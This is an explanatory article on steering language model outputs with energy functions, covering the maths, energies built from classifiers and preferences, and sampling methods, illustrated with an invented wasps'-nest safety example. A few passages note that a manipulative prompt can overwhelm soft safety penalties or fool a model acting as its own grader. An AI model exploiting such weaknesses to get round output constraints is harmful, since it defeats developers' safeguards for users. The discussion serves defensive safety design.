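# Constraining language model outputs with energy functions

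## What an energy function is and how it constrains a language model

An energy function assigns a number to every possible answer from a language model, low for answers the function's designers want and high for answers they do not. The name comes from statistical physics, where a system at a fixed temperature is more likely to be in a low-energy state than a high-energy one. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text, so they give at least a little probability to almost anything people write, including abuse and dangerous instructions. Developers can retrain a model to make such answers rarer, or add a filter that blocks them. A third approach, which overlaps with both, leaves the model unchanged and uses each answer's energy to raise or lower its probability.

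The method can be written in one line, but it is hard to find an energy function that captures what people mean by a word like "safe", and hard to sample answers from the altered model.

### How a language model gives a text its probability

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end.

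The probability of a whole text y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) points out that without the end marker, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would sum to one, so the total over all lengths would be infinite.

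The distribution p is the base model, the one to constrain.

### Adding the energy

Write E(y) for the energy of a complete text and λ (lambda) for the strength, a number that sets how hard the energy pushes against the base model. The constrained model, or target distribution, is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) over all possible texts. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Z goes by the name of partition function, another borrowing from physics. At λ = 0 nothing changes. At λ = 1 each extra unit of energy divides a text's weight by about 2.7, and at λ = 3 by about 20. In LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, the same constant appears as β, an "inverse temperature". Some papers also flip the sign and work with a potential equal to −E, so that high is good.

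In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The developers have a rule against advice that could burn or poison anybody. The example assumes that only four answers exist.

| Answer | Base probability | Energy | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Hard ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring a pest controller | 0.50 | 0 | 0.749 | 0.885 | 0.909 |
| Spray it with insecticide (no word on protective clothing) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.026 | 0 |
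| Pour petrol on it and light it | 0.15 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Leave it; the colony dies in winter | 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.091 |

At λ = 1, the four products p(y) · exp(−E(y)) are 0.500, 0.110, 0.007 and 0.050. They sum to Z = 0.668, and dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column.

The advice to wait for winter rose in probability from 0.05 to 0.075 because other answers lost probability. The pest controller answer and the advice to wait both have zero energy, so their ratio stays at ten to one at every strength, and any error in how the base model weighted them against each other remains. Only differences in energy affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all four energies would multiply every product and Z by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged.

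The target distribution can also be interpreted as a conditional probability. Suppose exp(−E) is the probability that a judge would pass an answer: 1 for the pest controller, 0.37 for the spray, 0.05 for the petrol and 1 for waiting. Then, by Bayes' rule, the target distribution at λ = 1 is the base model's distribution conditional on a pass, and Z = 0.668 is the share of the base model's answers that would pass. Setting λ = 3 is equivalent to requiring three independent passes. This interpretation holds only when the energy is the negative logarithm of such a probability, and many energies in use are not.

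### Why nobody can compute Z

With four answers, Z is a sum of four terms. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. There are 50,096⁴⁰ possible continuations, about 10¹⁸⁸, and computing Z requires the energy of every one.

The base model must also normalise, but it does so one position at a time, over the vocabulary only, which takes 40 sums of 50,096 terms, or about two million terms in all. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments, and normalising an energy function to paying the same debt in a single balloon payment. An ordinary language model can normalise in stages because it breaks the text into steps. An energy function scores the finished text as a whole, so it can penalise a contradiction between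 the first sentence and the last, but its normalising sum cannot be split into small sums over the vocabulary.

Comparing two answers doesn't require Z, because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. At λ = 1 the pest controller is 0.500/0.110, or about 4.5, times as likely as the spray, whatever other answers exist. Z can also be estimated by sampling because, as Deng and colleagues note, it is the average of exp(−λE) over texts drawn from the base model. Averaging this factor over a few thousand answers to the wasp question would give a value near 0.668. But an estimate of Z is not enough to generate text. Drawing even the first token correctly from the target distribution requires knowing, for each candidate token, the average of exp(−λE) over all its possible continuations. Deng and colleagues wrote down the formula for this but judged using it directly to be impractical.

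### The smallest change that lowers the energy

One could push down the probability of bad answers in any number of ways, so the choice of an exponential needs a reason. The usual one involves the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over texts drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under q to its probability under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if q gives any probability to a text that has zero probability under p, so if it is finite, the constrained model can produce only texts that the base model can already produce.

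Now fix an average energy, a, that the constrained model has to reach. Many distributions reach it. Let q* be the one of the form p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z, with λ chosen so that its average energy is a. For any other distribution q with the same average, substituting the definition of q* gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − λa − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*. So the exponential form is the smallest change to the base model, in KL divergence, that achieves the given average energy. Dai and Du (2026) derive this kind of result in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* using Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimising under a constraint. The multiplier is λ, which measures the extra KL divergence per unit of further reduction in average energy.

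In the wasp example, the base model's average energy is 0.75. Setting λ = 1 lowers it to 0.199, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.205. Reducing the probabilities of the spray and petrol answers by the same factor, and dividing the freed probability between the harmless answers in their original ratio, could reach the same average. But the divergence would be 0.256, because this method reduces the spray answer more than necessary and the petrol answer less. Setting λ = 3 lowers the average energy to 0.027 with a divergence of 0.491, and banning both answers completely gives a divergence of 0.598. Lowering the average from 0.199 to zero therefore adds 0.393 to the divergence, more than the 0.205 added by lowering it from 0.75 to 0.199.

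The argument is sound but has three limits. It depends on measuring change by KL divergence, and Dai and Du show that other divergences lead to other formulas, some with much heavier tails. It controls only an average, and at λ = 1 the petrol answer still appears about once in ninety draws. Finally, staying close to the base model is useful only to the extent that the base model is good. The result still explains why this form recurs, including in reinforcement learning, where training with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution.

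### Hard bans and soft penalties

A hard ban gives a forbidden answer infinite energy, or in practice a very large energy. Dai and Du set the energy to 0 inside the permitted set and to a large constant C outside it. With C = 10 on both the spray and the petrol, the two together keep a probability of about one in 27,000. As C goes to infinity, their probability goes to zero, and the remaining answers keep their old proportions, with probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091. Z is then the probability, here 0.55, that the base model would have complied without the constraint. In Miranda's example, a hard energy is the natural choice because the checker inside Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, either accepts a proof or rejects it, which amounts to an energy of zero or infinity.

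A soft penalty never reduces an answer's probability to zero. This helps when the energy function makes mistakes, as learned ones do, because a good answer wrongly given an energy of 1 becomes less likely but is still possible, whereas a ban would rule it out. Soft penalties can also be larger for a reckless answer than for a careless one, while a ban treats both alike.

A soft penalty can fail because its effect depends on the base model. Suppose a manipulative prompt raises the probability of the petrol answer to 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for a harmless one. With the same energies as before, 3 and 0, and λ at 1, the petrol answer still has a probability of 98%. Bringing it below 1% would take a λ of about 3.8. So a penalty that seems strong enough on ordinary questions can be nearly useless on the prompts that worry a safety team, and no single finite strength gives the same protection on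 every prompt. A hard ban works on this prompt, but it makes the model give an answer that the base model gave only one chance in a thousand, and that answer may be poor for that reason. If the ban covers every answer the base model can produce, Z is zero and the target distribution does not exist.

### Several energies at once

Developers rarely have just one requirement. The standard way to impose several is to add their energies, each with its own weight:

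E(y) = w₁E₁(y) + w₂E₂(y) + …

Since exp turns sums into products, each term multiplies the base probability by its own factor. For hard energies, the sum acts as a logical "and" because it is zero only for texts that satisfy every rule. Dai and Du also define an "or", −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)), which is low when either energy is low. It can express rules with exceptions, such as a ban on naming drug doses unless the question comes from a clinician.

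Adding soft energies is looser than joining conditions with "and", because a text can make up for a bad score on one term with a good score on another. The weights set how much each term counts. Suppose the wasp example gains a second energy for unhelpfulness, equal to 2 for the advice to wait until winter and 0 for the other answers. With both weights at 1, the probability of the waiting answer drops to 0.0108, so this harmless but unhelpful answer becomes less likely than the petrol answer, at 0.0120. Halving the weight on unhelpfulness raises the waiting answer to 0.029, against 0.012 for petrol. The energy functions are the same in both cases, so choosing the weights amounts to judging how much danger to accept in return for how much help.

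Choosing the weights for a sum of energies is hard because energies have no natural units. LeCun and colleagues called them "uncalibrated" in 2006 and warned that nothing guarantees a common scale between two separately trained models. Dai and Du repeat the point twenty years later, noting that someone has to set the weights when combining energies. They add that some training methods yield energies that are not logarithms of probabilities, even up to a constant. A sum of those energies still works as an objective to minimise, but it no longer corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Each added requirement also tends to make sampling harder, because the texts that satisfy all of them may be a small set far from what the base model usually writes.

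### Where the idea comes from

The form is older than neural language models. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, scored sentences by "features", meaning any property of the sentence that a program can compute, and published a longer account of whole-sentence exponential models in 2001. By Ou's account, the 2001 work improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, by only 1%, and the error rate in speech recognition by only 0.4%. The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues gave energy-based learning a general vocabulary that applied well beyond language, and advised against normalising when an application doesn't need probabilities. Wang and Ou (2017), in *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation*, kept a neural language model fixed and multiplied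 it by a learned exponential factor, an arrangement now called a residual energy-based model. On real test recordings, the word error rate fell only from 5.70% to 5.68%. When they also mixed in an older model based on word counts, it fell from 5.71% to 5.44%. Parshakova and colleagues used the same form in 2019, and a year later Deng and colleagues applied it to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. They obtained lower perplexity than ordinary language models, and text that human judges preferred. All of these energies were used to bring the base model closer to human writing. The same algebra can be used to hold a model to a rule that human writing often breaks, but these early results are not evidence that it works for that purpose.

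### Networks that are themselves energy functions

Since 2025, some new architectures have also been called "energy-based", which makes them easy to confuse with the method described here. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes a context and a candidate prediction and outputs an energy. The model starts from a random prediction and improves it by gradient descent, taking small steps that lower the energy. It has no separate base model to constrain. Low energy means that a prediction fits its context, so an abusive reply to an abusive thread can have low energy. The paper's main result is that the model's performance improves up to 35% faster than a standard transformer's as data, model size or computation grow.

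In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) moved the descent to the network's internal state, which is then decoded into an answer. Their system solved 99.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and did well on mazes, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard. The same month, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) reported in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* that a far simpler energy, modelled on work from the 1980s, solves 99.996% of those Sudokus after 42 milliseconds of training. A version with a single distinct weight, set by hand, solves them all. Hoover and colleagues conclude that high scores on such puzzles do not indicate performance on harder tasks.

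The gap is even wider for safety constraints on text. The rules of Sudoku are complete, they reduce to conflicts between pairs of cells, and a few lines of code can check any solution. No one has a comparable list of rules for harmful advice. A constrained language model must also stay close to a fluent base model, a requirement that a Sudoku solver doesn't have. The puzzle scores are not evidence that an energy function can distinguish the insecticide answer from a safe one.

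## Building the energy function from rules, classifiers and data

The energies of 0, 1 and 3 in the wasp example were given. In practice, developers have to build a function that assigns energies to new answers. They can start from a written rule, an existing classifier, a prompted language model, human preferences, or a network trained against the base model's own output. These sources differ in the resources they require and in what their scores mean. For instance, a classifier's score can be a probability, while a preference score has no fixed zero.

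### Written rules

A written rule takes the least work to turn into an energy function when a program can check it. *AdapTrack* (2025), a method for generating text under hard constraints, uses a function c that returns 1 for permitted text and 0 for forbidden text, with a target distribution proportional to p(y)·c(y). This is equivalent to the hard ban, with E(y) = −log c(y). The function also applies to unfinished text, where it returns 0 if no valid continuation exists, so a program can abandon that answer early.

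An energy function built from a rule needs no training data. If the rule is that replies must be valid computer code, the energy function is as good as the program that checks the code. A rule against advice that could burn or poison anybody can't be checked this way. A list of banned words that included "petrol" would also block the good advice never to pour petrol on a nest. It would miss the insecticide answer, which is unsafe because it doesn't mention protective clothing.

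### Turning a classifier into an energy

Many developers already have a safety classifier, a model that estimates whether a text breaks a rule. Suppose it returns c(y) = P(safe | y), the probability that a judge would call the answer safe. Set E(y) = −log c(y). The classifier's score then takes the place of the judge's probability in the wasp example, and the target at λ = 1 is exactly the base model conditioned on "safe", with Z equal to P(safe):

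q(y) = p(y) · P(safe | y) / P(safe) = p(y | safe)

"Safe" in this formula means that one judge has passed the answer once. In the wasp example, the insecticide answer has a 37% chance of passing, so some answers that pass once would fail a second inspection. Even with a perfect classifier, 11.5% of draws from the target at λ = 1 would fail a new inspection, compared with 33.2% of draws from the base model.

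The result also depends on how well the classifier is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are safe. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups texts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies this measure to guard models, which are language models that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Most guard models generate the label as text and don't directly output class probabilities, so a developer has to recover c from the probabilities of the label tokens.

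The derivation needs more than calibration in this sense. A classifier that returned 0.668 for every answer to the wasp question would be perfectly calibrated on that question but would leave the base model unchanged. Calibration guarantees only that each score level gets the right total probability in the target. Within a level, safe and unsafe answers keep their old proportions. The target is exactly the base model conditioned on "safe" only if c is right for each text separately.

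The classifier's scores also depend on which texts it was calibrated on. Suppose a developer calibrates it on an equal mix of safe and unsafe answers to the wasp question, although two thirds of the base model's answers are safe. The insecticide answer's score falls from 0.37 to 0.22, its energy rises from 1 to 1.49, and its probability in the target distribution drops from 0.165 to 0.109. The constraint is then too strict. On a manipulative prompt, where most of the base model's answers are unsafe, calibrating on an equal mix makes the constraint too lenient.

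Most classifiers compute a logit, log(c/(1 − c)), before converting it to a probability c. Using the negative logit as the energy causes a smaller problem, because the constraint then rewards answers for looking conspicuously safe. For two harmless answers with c = 0.999 and c = 0.99, the weights differ by less than 1% with E = −log c, but with the negative logit the first answer's weight is about ten times the second's.

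### Prompting a language model

When no classifier exists for a rule, a developer can write the rule into a prompt, for example one that has a language model grade the finished answer. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) graded helpfulness this way. With open models, they averaged the possible rating digits, weighting each by its probability. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, they averaged ten sampled ratings per answer, which still gives a fairly coarse scale.

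Another version puts the rule in the base model's own prompt and measures how much the answer's probability changes:

E(y) = log p(y) − log p(y | rule)

At λ = 1 the target is the prompted model. At λ = 2 the shift applies twice, so an answer that the rule made ten times rarer becomes a hundred times rarer, before normalising. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) similarly turns a written principle into a reward, treats that reward as a negative energy and applies it token by token.

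When a prompted model scores outputs against a written policy, changing the policy only requires editing a sentence. But the energy then reflects only the model's interpretation of that sentence. If the same model writes and grades the answers, a prompt that misleads it during writing may well mislead it during grading too.

### What preferences leave open

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. In energy notation, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as an answer to prompt x is

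P(y₁ preferred | x) = σ( E(x, y₂) − E(x, y₁) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training adjusts E to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trains an energy this way to rank worked solutions to reasoning problems, with correct solutions as the preferred ones.

Energies of 0 and 1 predict that the judge picks the first answer 73% of the time, and so do energies of 40 and 41. Adding any quantity b(x) that depends only on the prompt to every answer's energy changes no prediction, so comparisons within prompts cannot determine b(x), however many there are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw preference score as an absolute utility.

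The missing constant does not affect sampling, which depends only on differences in energy, but it matters for any decision that needs an absolute level. A cut-off such as "block everything above energy 2" could be strict on one prompt and meaningless on the next. Z also no longer equals the share of the base model's answers that would pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises a separate calibration step before using such scores for safety gating.

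In trained reward models, the constant is less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking of answers within each prompt, but when they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores had therefore carried information about which prompts had good answers. Pairwise training doesn't guarantee that scores carry this information, and the usual tests can't detect when it is missing. They also trained some models to match each prompt's average rating and others without that target. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained on the averages were slightly worse at ranking answers within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%)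 but selected a set rated 0.118 points higher.

Like the constant, the relation between an answer's score and its rank can vary from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) found this after scoring 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences. A single strength λ may therefore have a weak effect on one prompt and a strong effect on another.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the constant by letting annotators reject all the answers on offer. The score R is then the log-odds of choosing an answer over rejecting everything, so zero marks the boundary of acceptability for that prompt. They estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable as σ(R), which converts into the energy E = log(1 + exp(−R)) in the same way as any other classifier's probability.

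As a guardrail, the method cut false acceptances by 70% compared with taking the best-scored of many answers. The test used the sentiment of film reviews, so it provides little evidence of how well annotators could judge which advice is too dangerous to accept. Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data to even out acceptances and rejections, because that shifts the zero point, as the half-and-half mixture did for the classifier above.

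### Learning against the base model's own samples

The remaining approach builds the energy function from the differences between a collection of wanted texts, with distribution p_d, and the text the base model writes. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) trains a classifier to distinguish the wanted texts from "noise", here samples from the base model p, and derives the energy from the classifier.

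Mix the two kinds of text in equal numbers and let D(y) be the classifier's probability that y is a wanted text. Define the energy by D(y) = σ(−E(y)), so that low energy means "probably wanted". The loss is the ordinary one for a two-way classifier:

L = − average over wanted texts of log σ(−E(y)) − average over base samples of log σ(E(y))

To find the best possible energy, treat each text separately. A text y contributes −p_d(y) · log D(y) − p(y) · log(1 − D(y)) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives

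D(y) = p_d(y) / ( p_d(y) + p(y) )

The odds D/(1 − D) are then p_d(y)/p(y). By the definition of the energy the same odds are exp(−E(y)), so

E(y) = −log( p_d(y) / p(y) )

The optimal energy is E(y) = −log(p_d(y)/p(y)), so multiplying the base model p(y) by exp(−E(y)) gives p_d(y). Since p_d is a probability distribution, it already sums to one, and Z = 1. The classifier therefore learns the normaliser along with the energy, without a sum over 10¹⁸⁸ texts.

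The argument requires unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the ratio, and a base model that gives some probability to every wanted text. It also requires equal numbers of base samples and wanted texts. With ν base samples per wanted text and no correction, Z is 1/ν. Deng and colleagues proved the result for their model but still estimated Z, because they couldn't guarantee that training reached the optimum.

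The meaning of the energy depends on where the wanted texts come from. If they are the base model's own answers that a judge has passed, their distribution is p(y) · c(y) / P(safe), and the optimal energy is −log c(y) + log P(safe). This is the classifier energy shifted by a constant that makes Z equal to one. For the wasp question the shift is −0.40, and the four energies become −0.40, 0.60, 2.60 and −0.40. If professional pest controllers write the wanted answers instead, the energy also reflects every other difference between their answers and the base model's, such as length, spelling and use of Latin names, so an energy trained on those answers would penalise a safe reply for being chatty.

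A ranking version of NCE trains the network to pick out one wanted text mixed in with K base samples. The predicted probability that a candidate is the wanted text is its exp(−E) divided by the sum of exp(−E) over all K + 1 candidates. Dai and Du point out that this suits prompts well, because it doesn't need the right normaliser for each prompt, as the binary version does. However, any constant added to E cancels in the ratio, so the ranking version leaves the offset undetermined, as preference data does.

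The base model's probabilities also cancel, so a developer can train the energy function for a model that is available only through a service that returns text. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, a system that does this with a small language model as the energy function. Its first negative examples are the large model's answers, and later ones can be the adapted system's own earlier output.

### The 2020 experiment

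Deng and colleagues applied the binary version to news articles and novels. Their base model was a transformer with 203 million parameters, small by present standards. Given 120 tokens of real text, it generated the next 40. The energy network took all 160 tokens as input and averaged its internal states into a single number. The researchers tried both left-to-right networks, like the base model, and bidirectional ones, in which each token can draw on tokens both before and after it. Some of the bidirectional networks started from RoBERTa, which other researchers had already trained on additional text.

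The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out news from the CC-News collection. The right-hand column shows results on the same test for deeper language models of the same size. Ranges reflect the uncertainty in estimating Z.

| Model | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 203M parameters | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| Larger ordinary model, 408M | 15.74 | 13.92 |
| Base + left-to-right energy, 203M | 15.57–15.58 | 13.81–13.82 |
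| Base + bidirectional energy, 125M | 14.61–14.64 | 13.01–13.03 |
| Base + RoBERTa-Large energy, 355M | 13.97–14.00 | 12.10–12.16 |

The main result, a drop from 17.57 to about 14.0, came from the RoBERTa-Large version, which had more parameters than the larger ordinary model and benefited from outside data. The version with a 125-million-parameter energy is a fairer comparison because it used no outside data and had fewer parameters in total than the larger ordinary model. It still did better than that model by about 1.1 points. The left-to-right energy did only slightly better than the larger ordinary model, which suggests that most of the gain came from processing the text in both directions.

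Human raters then compared continuations of 333 news passages. They preferred the bidirectional versions to both the base model and the larger one in about 56% to 60% of comparisons. They preferred the left-to-right version in 53%, which was within the range of chance. Raters still preferred the human original to the best energy model's text in 55% of cases. The method was a real improvement for its time, but it took a lot of computation, because for each continuation the system drew 10,000 samples from the base model and picked one at random with weights exp(−E).

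### Why the negatives must be near misses

Deng and colleagues expected their network to learn the flaws of machine-written text rather than the merits of the wanted texts, because machine-written text had the simpler structure. The network can lower the loss either way, since the loss treats wanted texts and base samples symmetrically. Reweighting with such a network would mostly remove the worst samples and do little to find the best ones. With a weak base model, the task becomes trivial because the network only has to detect crude artefacts.

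At the exact optimum this asymmetry disappears, because the density ratio depends on both distributions. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and the classifier learns the easiest cues first. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, a longer companion paper, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) avoided generating negatives with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, because it tends to produce degenerate output that a classifier would detect easily. They also found that longer generated passages with less context made the task significantly easier.

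Easy negatives contribute little to training because a negative's influence on each step is proportional to the probability that the network currently gives to its being a wanted text. A negative that the network rejects with 99.9% confidence has a weight of 0.001, while one that it cannot tell from a wanted text has a weight of 0.5, which is 500 times as large.

Suppose a safety team trains an energy on courteous expert answers as positives and abusive forum posts as negatives. A network can bring the loss close to zero by detecting swear words. The insecticide answer is courteous and correctly spelled, so it would get a low energy. To teach the rule, the team needs pairs of answers that are nearly identical except that one breaks it, such as the insecticide answer with and without the sentence about protective clothing. It also needs acceptable answers that resemble violations, such as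 the warning never to use petrol, or the network will learn to penalise the topic.

Language models can produce such pairs in bulk. Dai and Du describe InF-Embed, a search model whose training data include instructions and queries that a language model altered slightly so that a different document becomes the right one. These alterations force the energy to depend on both the instruction and the query. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) combines coarse negatives, which differ in overall style, with counterfactual ones that test whether an answer depends on particular sentences.

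Training on near misses can distort the energy function, because the derivation above assumes that the negatives are samples from the base model. If they come from some other distribution n, the optimal energy becomes −log(p_d(y)/n(y)), and multiplying by p no longer gives p_d. Suppose insecticide answers make up 90% of the negatives but only 30% of the base model's output. Their energy is then too high by log 3, or 1.1, and the constrained model produces them at a third of the proper rate, before normalising. Correcting for this requires knowing n(y). Ou relays the advice to choose noise whose log-probability can be computed, but hand-edited answers don't meet that condition. A workable compromise is to train on near misses, treat the result as a classifier, and then calibrate it on labelled samples from the base model.

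Timing may matter too. Ou describes a variant of NCE that fits the noise distribution to the data as training goes on, so the task gets harder gradually. If the noise is too close to the data at the start, the task can be too hard for training to progress. The evidence on near misses is also mixed. *Score-Based Training for Energy-Based TTS Models* (2025) notes that energies for synthetic speech are sensitive to the quality of the negatives, but cites language-modelling work in which simple negatives gave better results. The argument for using near misses in safety training is strong, but it rests on the form of the loss and on related applications, and none of these experiments tested it on a safety rule.

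### Cheaper training, one token at a time

In the 2020 procedure, the base model had to generate whole continuations before training began, 16 for each news passage and 128 for each passage from a novel. This is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time. *MonArc*, Klein's write-up of a personal project, avoids this step by giving an energy to each next token instead of each text. The real text supplies the context at every position, so the base model can propose one alternative token for every position in a single parallel pass. A second pass scores the real tokens and the proposals together, with a mask that prevents each proposal from attending to the real token it replaces.

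Klein also replaced the NCE loss. With the sign converted, the new loss is the average energy of real tokens plus the average of exp(−E) over proposed tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_d = p · exp(−E), the same density ratio as before. The second average is Z, so the loss amounts to the usual language-modelling loss plus Z − log Z, a penalty that is smallest when Z is one. Klein recalls that the two losses performed very similarly but no longer has the NCE results.

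On short sequences, training took 2.3 times as long as for an ordinary model, and on long ones it took up to 4 times as long. A model with 163 million parameters learned about twice as much from the same data, so it performed roughly as well as an ordinary model given the same amount of computation.

Other recent designs avoid a large separate scoring network. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) adds a light module to a trained language model and trains it to tell the reference token from a few randomly sampled ones. It samples common tokens more often than rare ones, without using the base model's predictions, so by the derivation above the module's score is not a residual energy for that model. *OpenEBFM* (2026) uses a single transformer with two outputs, one for generating tokens and one for the energy, so it needs no separate scoring network.

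Scoring tokens instead of whole texts shrinks the normaliser from a sum over all texts to a sum over the vocabulary, and training no longer requires complete samples. It also changes what the energy can express. The insecticide answer is faulty because it omits a warning, not because any token is wrong. A token-level energy could penalise the end marker until the warning appears, so that the model can still add it. This wouldn't fix the petrol answer, because a later penalty can't remove the first sentence's instruction to pour petrol on the nest. The energy would have to rise earlier, at a token that is harmless in itself.

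## Drawing complete answers and reweighting them

The simplest way to apply an energy function is to sample complete drafts from the base model and choose among them by energy. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. Rejection sampling reproduces the target distribution exactly, but it may need an unlimited number of drafts. Importance resampling uses a fixed number of drafts and approximates the target distribution. Best-of-n also uses a fixed number, but it samples from a different distribution.

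### Rejection sampling

The program draws a draft y from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(−λE(y)), which never exceeds one as long as no energy is negative. If it rejects the draft, it draws another. In the wasp example at λ = 1, the program always accepts the pest controller answer, but accepts the insecticide answer 37% of the time and the petrol answer 5% of the time.

The accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly. The probability of drafting y and accepting it is p(y) · exp(−λE(y)). These probabilities sum to Z over all answers, so y's share of the accepted drafts is p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z = q(y). The program doesn't need to compute Z to accept or reject a draft.

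Since the program accepts a share Z of the drafts, it needs 1/Z drafts on average. That is 1.5 drafts in the wasp example at λ = 1, and 1.8 under a hard ban. The number rises when compliance is rare. If 1% of drafts comply with a hard rule, the program needs 100 drafts on average, but there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will comply. It takes 299 drafts to have a 95% chance of at least one that complies. On the manipulative prompt described earlier, where the base model gives the petrol answer 99.9% of the time, a hard ban would take 1,000 drafts on average. With a soft penalty at λ = 1, the program needs about 20 drafts per answer and still returns the petrol answer nearly every time.

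Rejection sampling also needs a lower bound on the energy. If some energies are negative, the program must first subtract the lowest one from all of them. Nobody knows the lowest value of a learned energy function, and an energy trained on preferences can have a different offset for every prompt. Guessing too high makes the sampling inexact. Guessing too low keeps it exact, but at λ = 1 each unit of unnecessary margin divides the acceptance rate by 2.7.

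### Importance resampling

Importance resampling draws a preset number of drafts, n, gives each the weight w = exp(−λE), and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Deng and colleagues generated their text this way. The method needs no lower limit on the energy, because only differences in energy affect the choice.

With n = 1 the procedure returns whatever the base model wrote, and as n grows its output approaches the target distribution. For any finite n the output is biased towards the base model, because a bad draft's weight is compared only with the weights of the other drafts in its batch. With two drafts for the wasp question, there is a 2% chance that both recommend petrol, in which case the output does too, whatever the weights.

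*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same procedure under another name. It proves that the KL divergence between the target and the output is at most log(1 + CV²/n), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If energies lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is also at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. By this second bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 3 drafts at λ = 1 and about 55,000 at λ = 10. The bounds are loose. In the wasp example with ten drafts, the first bound is 0.032, while the actual divergence is about 0.001. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also resamples partial texts. It bounds the error by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many drafts.

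The number of drafts needed depends on how far the target is from the base model. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, studied the closely related problem of estimating averages under a target from weighted samples. They showed that about exp(KL(q‖p)) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log of the ratio q/p doesn't vary too much. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the result for rare events. For a hard ban, exp(KL(q‖p)) equals 1/Z, which is also the average number of drafts rejection sampling needs for each one it accepts.

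For the wasp question at λ = 1, the number of drafts needed is only 1.2. But KL divergences add up over independent parts of a text. If an answer had 50 independent parts, each needing as large a shift as the wasp answer, the divergence would be about 10.2 and the number of drafts about 28,000. Real answers aren't made of independent parts, but the calculation shows why choosing among complete drafts takes so much computation when a constraint affects every sentence.

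### Effective sample size

If a few drafts carry nearly all the weight, a large batch offers little more choice than a small one. The usual check is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

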